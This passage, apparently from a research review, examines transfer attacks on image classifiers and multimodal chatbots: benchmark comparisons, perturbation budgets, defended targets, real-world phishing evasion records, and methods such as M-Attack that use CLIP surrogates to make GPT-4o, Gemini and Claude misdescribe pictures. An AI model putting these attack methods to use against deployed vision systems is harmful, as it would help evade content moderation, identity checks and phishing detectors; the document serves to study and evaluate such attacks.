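| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| RAP | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Patch-wise | 64.0% | 19.8% | 42.2% |

Each attack ranks first in one column. A paper that tested only convolutional networks would report RAP as a clear improvement on VMI-FGSM and would not show that the patch-wise attack barely works on transformers.

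### TA-Bench

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench to remove several of these advantages. It includes more than 30 attacks, and its main tests use ten models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and one of another type. Each model serves as the surrogate in turn, with the others as targets. The tests use 5,000 pictures that all the targets classify correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255.

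The benchmark measures how often the targets still give the correct label, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues average this accuracy over targets and then over surrogates. They also report the averages for the best and worst surrogates, which show whether an attack depends on choosing a good surrogate.

They first tested combinations of optimisers and random image changes, using one altered copy per step to limit computation. The strongest combination added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum. It reduced the targets' accuracy to 42.42%. With two other forms of momentum, accuracy was 42.45% and 42.46%. The three results differ by at most 0.04 points, or two images in 5,000, which is too little to favour any of them.

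Adding more kinds of random change usually made the attack stronger, but adding brightness scaling to the best combination weakened it, raising the targets' accuracy to 43.12%. Adding Admix, which scales the picture and mixes in other pictures, raised it to 44.11%. Both changes had looked useful in earlier work, but they did not help once the attack also dropped patches.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing new ideas on top of a strong combination of existing techniques. Suppose a plain attack succeeds on 20% of pictures, adding a new loss function raises this to 40%, and adding random resizing alone raises it to 60%. If both work by reducing overfitting to the surrogate, using them together may still give only 60%. In that case, a test against the plain attack would show a 20-point gain from the loss function, but an attacker who already used resizing would gain nothing by adding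 it.

They also found that many papers left out the target's normal preprocessing. A ResNet-50, for example, usually receives an image resized to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped to the central 224 by 224. Earlier researchers often fed in adversarial images without preprocessing, or only resized them. For I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate, restoring the normal steps raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%.

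Preprocessing lowered the error rate from 13.84% to 12.21%, preventing about one in eight errors. Some of those errors may not have come from the attack. If Li and colleagues selected pictures that the models classified correctly with normal preprocessing, removing it could have caused a few mistakes even on clean pictures. The drop is much smaller than the one Parlayıcı and colleagues found when they aligned faces before testing cloaks.

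### Older attacks that later ones did not beat

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues accompanies a review of more than one hundred attacks. Most of its untargeted tests use a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The 13 targets are the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems.

Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that several later attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM or DEM. The table lists those attacks, along with the same comparison for two other groups. Generation-based attacks mostly train a network to produce perturbations.

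| Group | Older attack | Its average success | Later attacks with a lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 10 of 21: I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM, VA-I-FGSM, PC-I-FGSM, IE-FGSM, GNP, MIG, DTA, GI-FGSM, AdaMSI-FGM |
| Picture changes | DEM | 68.1% | 7 of 15: Admix, ATTA, PAM, LPM, US-MM, MFI, MaskBlock |
| Several surrogates | Averaging, from 2016 | 66.8% | 5 of 7: Ghost, SVRE, LGV, CWA, SMER |
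| Generation-based | CDTP | 69.6% | 5 of 6: ADA, GE-ADVGAN, DiffAttack, FAP, DSVA |

The third row is the most surprising. Liu and colleagues introduced the averaging method, which treats every surrogate equally, in 2016. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that four later methods, which adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients, outperform it. In their own results, only AdaEA does better on average, by 0.3 points, while SVRE, SMER and CWA trail by 0.6, 1.5 and 7.1 points.

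Ghost and LGV are harder to judge. Both create variants of a single network, and their lower success on VGG-16 suggests that, unlike the averaging method, they did not use it as a surrogate. Their low averages may therefore reflect fewer surrogates. A low average can also reflect a different aim. DiffAttack's designers, for example, gave up some success to make the changes less visible.

All these averages include the surrogate, which the attacker can inspect, so they partly measure direct attacks. MFI's average is lower than DEM's (67.8% to 68.1%) only because MFI fools the ResNet-50 surrogate less often. Over the other twelve targets, MFI is marginally ahead, with 65.6% to 65.5%. Excluding the surrogate also widens the single-step FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from less than three points to seven.

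The targeted tests, which used 300 steps, have the same problem of weak baselines. Among input-transformation attacks designed for targeted use, Everywhere Attack had the highest average, 41.3%, and Wang, Ge and colleagues call it state of the art. But L2T, which they class as untargeted, averaged 56.6% on the same targeted task.

### Results on defended targets

The five defended targets differ so much that an average over them means little. One is a classifier adversarially trained with Wong and colleagues' one-step method. Three are purifiers: HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The fifth uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered pictures.

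| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| DIM | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
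| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

HGD, the defence that won the 2017 competition, is now fooled by MEF, OPS and DRA on most images. DRA is the strongest attack against adversarial training and randomised smoothing, while OPS is the strongest against the purifiers. TIM, which blurs the gradient, is weaker than DIM on every undefended target but stronger on DiffPure. An attack's rank on undefended models is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on defended ones.

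The first three attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained classifier, and much of that is probably clean error, as explained in the first section. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not report the clean error, but readers can estimate it.

The lowest score against this target in their tables is 38.4%, from a generation-based attack called ADA. The target's clean error cannot be much higher than that unless attacks often correct existing mistakes. The same reasoning works for HGD, where ADA scored 1.4% and Sharma and colleagues had measured a clean error of 1.7% on the same public set of images.

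The clean-error equation from the first section then gives the success rate on images the classifier originally got right, assuming the attack corrects none of the classifier's mistakes.

| Assumed clean error | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 37% | 53% |
| 30% | 14% | 14% | 15% | 44% | 58% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 51% | 64% |

The top row is probably closest to the truth, since FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score almost the same on this classifier but not on VGG-16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that seven attacks crafted on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% to 2.2% of images. They used a different robust model, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and only images that every system classified correctly before the attack.

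But Awad and colleagues' attacks from standard surrogates succeeded on an estimated 25% of pictures at 16/255, although their targets were trained on perturbations of only 2/255. The real success rate of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM could therefore lie between about 3% and 25%. Running the classifier once on the unaltered pictures would settle the question.

Clean error matters much less in targeted tests, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes rarely match the chosen label. On the same classifier, every targeted attack except OPS scored 0.3% or less. OPS scored 45.2%, and between 36.3% and 70.0% on the other four defended targets. Wang, Ge and colleagues write that all the targeted attacks of this kind had limited effect on defences, which does not fit the OPS results. OPS also scored far lower on ordinary models, with 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. Other researchers should reproduce this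 odd pattern before relying on it.

### The same attacks in two benchmarks

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran several of the same attacks using the code that Wang, Ge and colleagues had published. Both teams used images from the 2017 competition's public set, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, but their results for two types of transformer differ widely.

| Attack | ViT, Wang, Ge and colleagues | ViT-B, Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Swin, Wang, Ge and colleagues | Swin-B, Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
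|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 90.6% | 65.0% | 96.3% | 67.2% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 33.8% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| AWT | 60.0% | 39.2% | 81.3% | 46.4% |
| P2FA | 43.7% | 16.2% | 83.2% | 33.4% |
| FAP | 16.0% | 11.2% | 32.6% | 15.4% |

Clean error cannot explain gaps this large. I-FGSM scored only 15.7% on Swin, so Swin's clean error was probably no higher than that. Even if it was 15.7%, MEF fooled Swin on about 86% of the images that Swin classified correctly before the attack, nearly twice the rate on Swin-B.

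Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only pictures that all their systems classified correctly, and such pictures may be harder to attack. The transformers may have differed in size, and the two ResNet-50 surrogates may have had different parameters. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that torchvision, a widely used software library, now offers more robust versions of its ResNet models, which they recommend using. A paper that names only "ResNet-50" therefore leaves out a detail that could change its results.

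Among these five attacks, OPS ranks first and FAP last on both types of transformer in both benchmarks, but MEF ranks second in one and third in the other. Large differences between attacks seem to be more consistent across benchmarks than small ones, and every percentage depends on the benchmark as well as the attack.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also recommend saving altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, because some tests use fractional colour values that such files cannot store. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, for example, each step changes a value by 1.6. Saving rounds every value to a whole number, and the JPEG format also compresses the picture. The team also recommends reporting how much computation each attack uses, since many recent attacks gain their advantage from extra copies of the picture.

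### Stricter rules

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an untargeted test at 16/255 can mistake damage to the picture for a weakness that models share. They propose four checks:

- Use a budget of 4/255 for the main untargeted test.
- Run a targeted test at 16/255, because general damage rarely produces one chosen label.
- Test transfer between a standard and an adversarially trained model with the same architecture, to separate the effect of architecture from that of training.
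- Use only pictures that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

They also allow each attack only one surrogate and no queries to the target. The table gives the average success of seven attacks from a ResNet-50 on three undefended classifiers. The last column shows how often the targeted attack worked on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted on the surrogate, 16/255 |
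|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

The smaller budget cut every rate by more than half, and most by much more. At 4/255 the attacks still fooled the surrogate on at least 94% of pictures, but the perturbations were too small to transfer.

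The targeted results are less convincing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to poor transfer, but AWT and BFA usually failed on their own surrogate, so they had few successes to transfer. Most of the seven attacks were also designed for untargeted use, and they ran for only ten steps. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the L2T attack ran for 300 steps and produced the chosen label on 41.5% of pictures with ViT and 84.3% with Swin. A fair targeted test should include attacks built or tuned for targeted use and run them for enough steps to succeed on the surrogate.

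The third check worked better and confirmed that a shared architecture does little to help attacks transfer between standard and robust models. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, none of the seven attacks succeeded on more than 6.4% of images when transferred in either direction between the standard and the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

In the same experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations directly on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. PGD fooled it on 32.2% of pictures, but the newer attacks OPS and P2FA did so on only 13.4% and 2.0%. Techniques that stop an attack from overfitting a standard surrogate can evidently also stop it from finding the errors of a robust one. OPS had a large advantage over PGD on ordinary models, but the two transferred about equally well among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, at 5.9% and 5.8%.

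To compare targets that differ in robustness, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the success of the same attack when computed directly on the target:

normalised rate = transfer rate / direct rate

Dividing an attack's transfer success rate by its direct success rate on the target shows how much of the target's known weakness an attacker can exploit from outside, but this ratio should not be used to rank attacks. From the robust ResNet-50 to a robust ViT-B, PGD transfers on 8.4% of images and OPS on 9.0%. Directly on ViT-B, PGD succeeds on 42.0% and OPS on 17.4%. The ratios are therefore 20% for PGD and 52% for OPS, and OPS looks much better mainly because its direct attack is weaker. Dividing both transfer rates by the success rate of the strongest known direct attack would avoid this problem.

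Selecting only pictures that every system classifies correctly also shrinks the test set. If ten models each classified 80% of pictures correctly and their mistakes were independent, only about 11% of the pictures would remain. Real models share many mistakes, so more would be left, but each added model still removes some. The remaining pictures are easier to classify, and they differ between studies that use different models. If studies published each target's clean error alongside the results for all pictures, readers could make the correction themselves.

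### The case for keeping 16/255

Wang, Ge and colleagues use a budget of 16/255, the largest of the four in the 2017 competition, and their only justification is that it is common practice. There are good reasons to keep this budget, but it should not be the only one.

At 4/255, most undefended targets are too hard for the test to separate the attacks. Six of the seven attacks in the comparison by Wang, Zheng and colleagues scored between 2.8% and 8.6%. FAP's lead over P2FA, 5.7% to 5.5%, is a difference of three results out of 1,500. At 16/255, P2FA leads FAP by 13 points. The problem is worse in targeted tests at 4/255, where six of the seven attacks never succeeded. Wang, Zheng and colleagues themselves advise against using targeted tests at 4/255 as a main test.

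A strict limit on visibility is also more realistic for some attacks than for others. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter needs people to recognise what it shows, but may not care if the noise is visible. Testing only at 4/255 would understate what that attacker can do. The smaller budget is more realistic for a picture that a human moderator will examine.

Researchers have published a decade of results at 16/255, so dropping it would also make new attacks impossible to compare with most old ones. The two 2026 benchmarks show that such comparisons are already unreliable, but rerunning a few older attacks at the same budget can reveal how far a new setup differs from earlier ones.

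The objection about damaged pictures remains. Besides using a smaller budget, researchers could address it by testing random noise with the same overall size as each attack's perturbation. This would help show how much of the success at 16/255 comes from damage alone.

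## From laboratory rates to deployed systems, 2022 to 2026

Benchmarks measure how often a perturbed picture changes one model's answer. A deployed product may also resize the picture, check it with other detectors and send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and the attacker usually knows less about it than about a public ImageNet classifier. Researchers have measured some of these differences, but mostly one at a time and in the laboratory. There is even less evidence of criminals using transfer attacks. In the best-documented case, attackers evaded a commercial phishing detector with simple edits such as blurring a logo.

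### Different training data and labels

Most benchmarks train the surrogate and target on the same pictures, which an attacker can't do if a company's data is private. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), Richards, Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of classes that both models had learned and, within those classes, the share of training pictures they had in common. They always used the same architecture for both models and attacked with PGD, using a very large budget of 0.3, or about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They measured success by how much accuracy the target lost.

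| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared pictures | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Sharing more pictures helped the attacker on both 100-class datasets, but CIFAR-10 showed the opposite, and Richards and colleagues could not explain why. On the 100-class datasets, success also varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes, so an attacker with only one chance cannot rely on a good average.

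Randomly hiding some of the surrogate's classes while computing the perturbation, and averaging the results over 100 such choices, made attack success more predictable. Success then hardly depended on the number of shared classes. An attacker could therefore estimate a lower limit on success by testing two of their own models that share few classes and no pictures.

The two models in these tests learned from parts of one dataset, collected and labelled in the same way, even when they had no pictures in common. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected separate datasets from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 24 models per task, varying the search engine, the architecture and the balance between the two classes, and used each model to craft attacks on all the others.

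A difference in architecture between the surrogate and the target reduced transfer most. Attacks did much better when the two shared an architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines. The translation-invariant attack by Dong and colleagues did best, fooling the target on nearly every picture in half of the conditions for the men-and-women task.

These results probably understate how much keeping training data private hinders attackers. Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each dataset, but don't mention removing photos that both search engines returned. They also fine-tuned existing architectures. If models with the same architecture started from the same public weights, they had much in common before they were trained on separate pictures. A company that builds its product on a public model would give attackers the same advantage.

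Their statistical test of the data source doesn't settle the question either. It compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. The attacking and target models have different training data in both cases, so the test cannot show how much that difference lowers the success rate. The matched comparison in the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues is clearer evidence that shared training data can help an attack.

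Class balance also affected the results. When one class made up only 20% of the target's training pictures, attackers could easily make its pictures pass for the larger class, but the reverse was very difficult. Forbidden pictures may be similarly rare in a moderation service's training data, which would make them easier to disguise unless the company corrects the imbalance.

### Resizing and recompression

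Many websites shrink and recompress pictures on upload, and shrinking weakens a perturbation's fine patterns more than its coarse ones. Suppose a site halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If a perturbation changes each pixel value by +8 or −8 independently, the typical change after averaging is 4. If all four pixels in each block change in the same direction, the change remains 8.

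The measured effects of preprocessing range from small, for the normal resizing and cropping in TA-Bench, to very large, for face alignment before recognition. Because an attacker usually doesn't know which steps the target uses, Li and colleagues advise resizing the whole image to the surrogate's normal input size without cropping it.

Recompression mainly stops attackers who do not account for it. In the purifier tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, strong JPEG compression stopped most plain PGD attacks but few of those computed through a diffusion purifier. The attacks were computed and tested on the same classifier, so the tests did not measure how well such perturbations would survive both an upload and a change of model.

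### Several detectors in sequence

If a picture has to pass three detectors, its chance of getting through is

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃

where p₂ and p₃ are the chances of passing the second and third detectors after passing the earlier ones. If an attack passes each detector 80% of the time and the results are independent, P is 51%. If the same pictures fool all three detectors, P stays at 80%. Transfer between similar models makes the second outcome more likely, but a perturbation has no effect on a check of the sender's account history.

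In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's deployed spam detector, which has four layers that each mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision depends on several layers and isn't immediate. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions get through, and only with great effort, but they don't give a rate for each layer.

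### Human review, updates and query limits

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how one security company combines a model with human review. Its detector compares a web page with the sites of well-known brands:

1. If the page is identical to a brand's known site, the detector accepts it.
2. Otherwise, the detector calculates how confident it is that the page imitates a brand.
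3. High confidence leads to a phishing verdict, and low confidence to acceptance.
4. Pages in between go to an analyst. Confirmed phishing pages join a collection of malicious samples, and the company uses difficult cases to improve its detectors.

Suppose the upper threshold is 0.9 and the lower one is 0.3. An attack that reduces the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 prevents an automatic verdict. A laboratory test might count that as a success, but in this system the page goes to an analyst. According to Draganovic and colleagues, users could still see such pages, so review may come too late for the first visitors.

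A phishing page also has to fool its visitors. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 unsuspecting people real phishing pages that had evaded automatic detection. Some pages deceived most participants, including computing experts, but others were easy to recognise, so an edit that gets a page past the detector can still alert visitors to the scam.

Retraining on difficult cases changes the target model over time, but there is little direct evidence of how much this protects it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that changing detectors are especially hard to evade, but it concerns network traffic. The closest evidence for images comes from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who found that perturbations made with 2015 models did much less damage to a 2020 model, which also had a different architecture.

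Query limits can stop an attacker from testing many versions and keeping the best one, although they can't stop a query-free transfer attack. In the deepfake study, choosing the best version this way more than tripled the success rate. Delaying the verdict has a similar effect, because the attacker may not know which version worked or which layer blocked the others.

The number of queries is a poor measure of the total effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

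### What real evaders did

Apruzzese and colleagues began their study after a 2022 research seminar where industry participants remarked that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its deployed deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not classify 9,000 samples with confidence, and experts had to review them.

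Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, counts them:

| Change to the page | Count |
|---|---|
| Different style for the company name | 25 |
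| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, and the project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. If the counts refer to those pages, many of them combined several changes. According to the ATLAS record, other parts of the company's system caught the sites after they evaded the visual model.

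This is good evidence that simple edits work against a deployed detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody used computed perturbations. The sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. An attack that pushed confidence below the lower threshold would have made the detector accept the page, so no analyst would have reviewed it. People inspecting screenshots could also miss a small perturbation. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and inspection caught every perturbation, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%, or about 270 of the 9,000 samples. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

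Later papers have repeated the finding without adding new incident data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies transfer attacks on a deployed malware detector, acknowledges that a real adversary might try random changes instead.

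Alecci and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yuan, Tang and colleagues, *Stealthy Porn*, which found that social network users evaded pornography detectors with simple image filters. In Alecci and colleagues' own tests, simple edits such as noise, blurring or a black square outperformed optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. But the tests allowed very visible damage to the images, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks that have to stay hidden.

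### Crimes and demonstrations in the incident records

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security company Trend Micro counted only 31 accepted case studies since 2020 when it contributed its own. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) states that the case studies include both real attacks and realistic exercises, so the number of entries is not a count of crimes.

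A tax fraud in China shows how labels can mislead. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, two people used a camera attack to get into a local government's tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", and a fact sheet by MITRE (2023) calls it an "adversarial attack". But PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes criminals using a virtual camera app to show the face recogniser a generated video, and mentions no perturbation computed on a surrogate. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* category covers both deepfakes and specially crafted data, so a count of its cases would not show how many involved each.

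Several other ATLAS cases are demonstrations by security staff:

- MITRE's own team caused a chosen error in a commercial face identification service with a physical attack, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*.
- Microsoft's Azure team prepared adversarial data offline and replayed it against a production service. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* states that they used the target model itself, so they didn't need transfer.
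- The Azure team also set out to alter a picture automatically and repeatedly until a new Microsoft product misclassified it, in an exercise described in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*.
- Staff at the biometric company iProov used face-swapping software to pass remote identity checks in a test environment, as reported in SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

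None of these cases documents a criminal using a query-free transfer attack on an image classifier. The phishing case involved real attackers trying to evade detection, but they made the listed changes by hand.

### Rare or unrecorded

One explanation for the missing incidents is that criminals have easier methods. Blurring a logo takes seconds and requires no surrogate model, and a deepfake can defeat an identity check without an adversarial perturbation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a post quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example.

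Once someone has built a transfer-attack tool, others can use it without understanding gradients. Many people downloaded Fawkes to protect their own photos, which isn't evidence of crime but does show that ordinary people will use transfer attacks when the software is free and easy to run.

The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody records them. A company that accepts a perturbed picture as harmless has no reason to investigate it, and an investigator who later finds the picture may blame an ordinary classification error. Incident databases include only attacks that someone notices and reports, and the same limit applies to the voluntary site for sharing AI incidents that MITRE launched in September 2024.

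For phishing pages, the data favours the first explanation, since low-effort edits clearly worked. For images sent to moderation or face recognition services, there is too little public evidence to choose between the explanations.

A company could test both explanations by having people review a random sample of the pictures its system accepted, including those accepted with high confidence, to find the ones it should have blocked. Investigators could then compare each of these with the unaltered original, where one exists, and check whether the difference follows the gradient of a public model. If easier methods explain the missing incidents, most of the differences would be crops, filters and other ordinary edits. If attacks go unrecorded, some differences would match a surrogate model's gradient much more closely than expected by chance. A negative result would rule out only the surrogates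 and attacks that investigators tried, because perturbations from different standard models usually have little in common.

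## Proprietary multimodal models, 2023 to 2026

Multimodal models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that also accept images. People use them to describe photos and answer questions about them, and a company can use one to check whether an uploaded picture breaks its rules. Their developers keep the parameters secret, so an attacker who cannot send many queries has to rely on transfer. In 2023, a transfer attack succeeded on about a fifth of the pictures sent to Google's Bard. By 2026, the best attack's reported success rates were 77% to 86% on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The rates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a written answer matches the attacker's goal, and the two main studies used different thresholds.

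### Why CLIP became the usual surrogate

Yinpeng Dong, first author of the momentum attack that won the 2017 competition, later led an early test on a commercial chatbot, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack on Bard succeeded on 22% of pictures and that Bard rejected another 5%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used two public image-text models, CLIP and BLIP, as surrogates. Most later attacks on commercial multimodal models have also used CLIP.

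CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which map images and captions into the same embedding space. Training on captioned images places each image close to its own caption and far from other captions. A photo of a street market therefore ends up near the words "street market" and near other photos of markets.

This makes CLIP a more flexible surrogate than an ImageNet classifier, which offers an attacker only 1,000 labels. With CLIP, the attacker can aim for any scene they have a picture of. If x is the original picture, x_g the picture whose content the attacker wants the model to report (the goal picture) and δ the perturbation, the shared objective is to maximise

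cos( f(x + δ), f(x_g) ), with no value in δ larger than ε

The attacker can target a caption c instead by replacing f(x_g) with g(c), but Zhao, Pang and colleagues found that targeting an image worked better. The Fawkes cloak has nearly the same objective, except that its encoder recognises faces and its target is a photo of another person.

The attack can transfer because a multimodal model also begins by encoding the picture, and its language component works from that encoding. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared the late layers of two CLIP models with those of two open multimodal models, LLaVA and InternVL. The encoders were similar, and some of the closest matches came before the final layer. Outsiders can't make this comparison for GPT or Claude, so the main evidence that those models represent pictures similarly is that the attacks work on them.

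### Judging a written answer

A multimodal model returns sentences instead of a label, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. Both main studies used a second language model as a judge:

1. The target model describes the altered picture.
2. The same model describes the unaltered goal picture.
3. The judge compares the two descriptions and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1.
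4. The attack succeeds if the score is above a threshold.

Nie and colleagues instructed their judge to give a score of 0.0 to 0.2 for completely different subjects, 0.3 to 0.5 for the same general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with some details missing or a different perspective. If the goal picture shows a street market, an answer about people walking through a city might score 0.4, and an answer that mentions a market but no stalls might score 0.65. Both answers would pass the threshold of 0.3 that Li, Zhao and colleagues set, but only the second would pass Nie and colleagues' threshold of 0.5.

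Having one model write both descriptions reduces the effect of its wording habits. But vague descriptions tend to resemble each other, and the instructions also tell the judge to overlook minor details. In one example, Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble a photo of sheep in a field. Several models' descriptions included sheep inside a truck or trailer, and some also included Yamaha, the brand on the boat. These descriptions combine elements of both pictures, so a high score doesn't mean the description leaves out the original. Nie and colleagues don't name the judge model, which makes their scores hard to reproduce exactly.

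Neither study's main results show how often an unaltered picture matches the attack's target by chance. The success rates of the weakest attacks give a rough upper limit, because an attack is unlikely to remove many chance matches. COA, an attack tested by Nie and colleagues, succeeded on an average of 0.6% of pictures across ten models, and the weakest attacks in the 2025 tests succeeded on 0% to 2%. Chance matches and image degradation therefore explain almost none of the high success rates.

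### M-Attack and the 90% claim

Li, Zhao and colleagues began with images on which earlier attacks had failed. The commercial models often described these images vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 did so in 45% to 76% of the failures, depending on the attack. The models had evidently detected the perturbation without recognising the content it was meant to convey.

Their own method, M-Attack, compares random parts of the altered picture with the target image instead of always using the whole picture. The perturbation must therefore suggest the target in many overlapping regions, which gives it more recognisable detail. Comparing whole pictures produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, which is another case of overfitting. M-Attack also averages over three CLIP models, and using only one reduced success by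 about 40%.

The main tests used 100 pictures from the 2017 competition's development set and a budget of 16/255. Besides the judge, Li, Zhao and colleagues used a keyword test. They listed several keywords for each goal picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o check which ones matched the target's description. They reviewed 20% of these results by hand.

| Target model | Judge's score above 0.3 | At least one keyword | About half the keywords | All keywords |
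|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues claim an "Over 90% Success Rate" in their paper's subtitle, and the judge's scores support that figure for the three OpenAI models. With 100 pictures, a measured rate of 95% is consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. But the threshold for success was lenient, and only slightly more than half of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 descriptions contained about half the keywords. Requiring every keyword is probably too strict, since an ordinary description of the goal picture might also omit one. The researchers don't report keyword matches for the models' descriptions of the unaltered goal pictures, which would show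 how strict the test is.

Halving the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 26% on GPT-4o, from 46% to 11% on Gemini 2.0, and from 5% to 1% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the best earlier attack succeeded only 5% of the time on GPT-4o.

### The same attack on newer models

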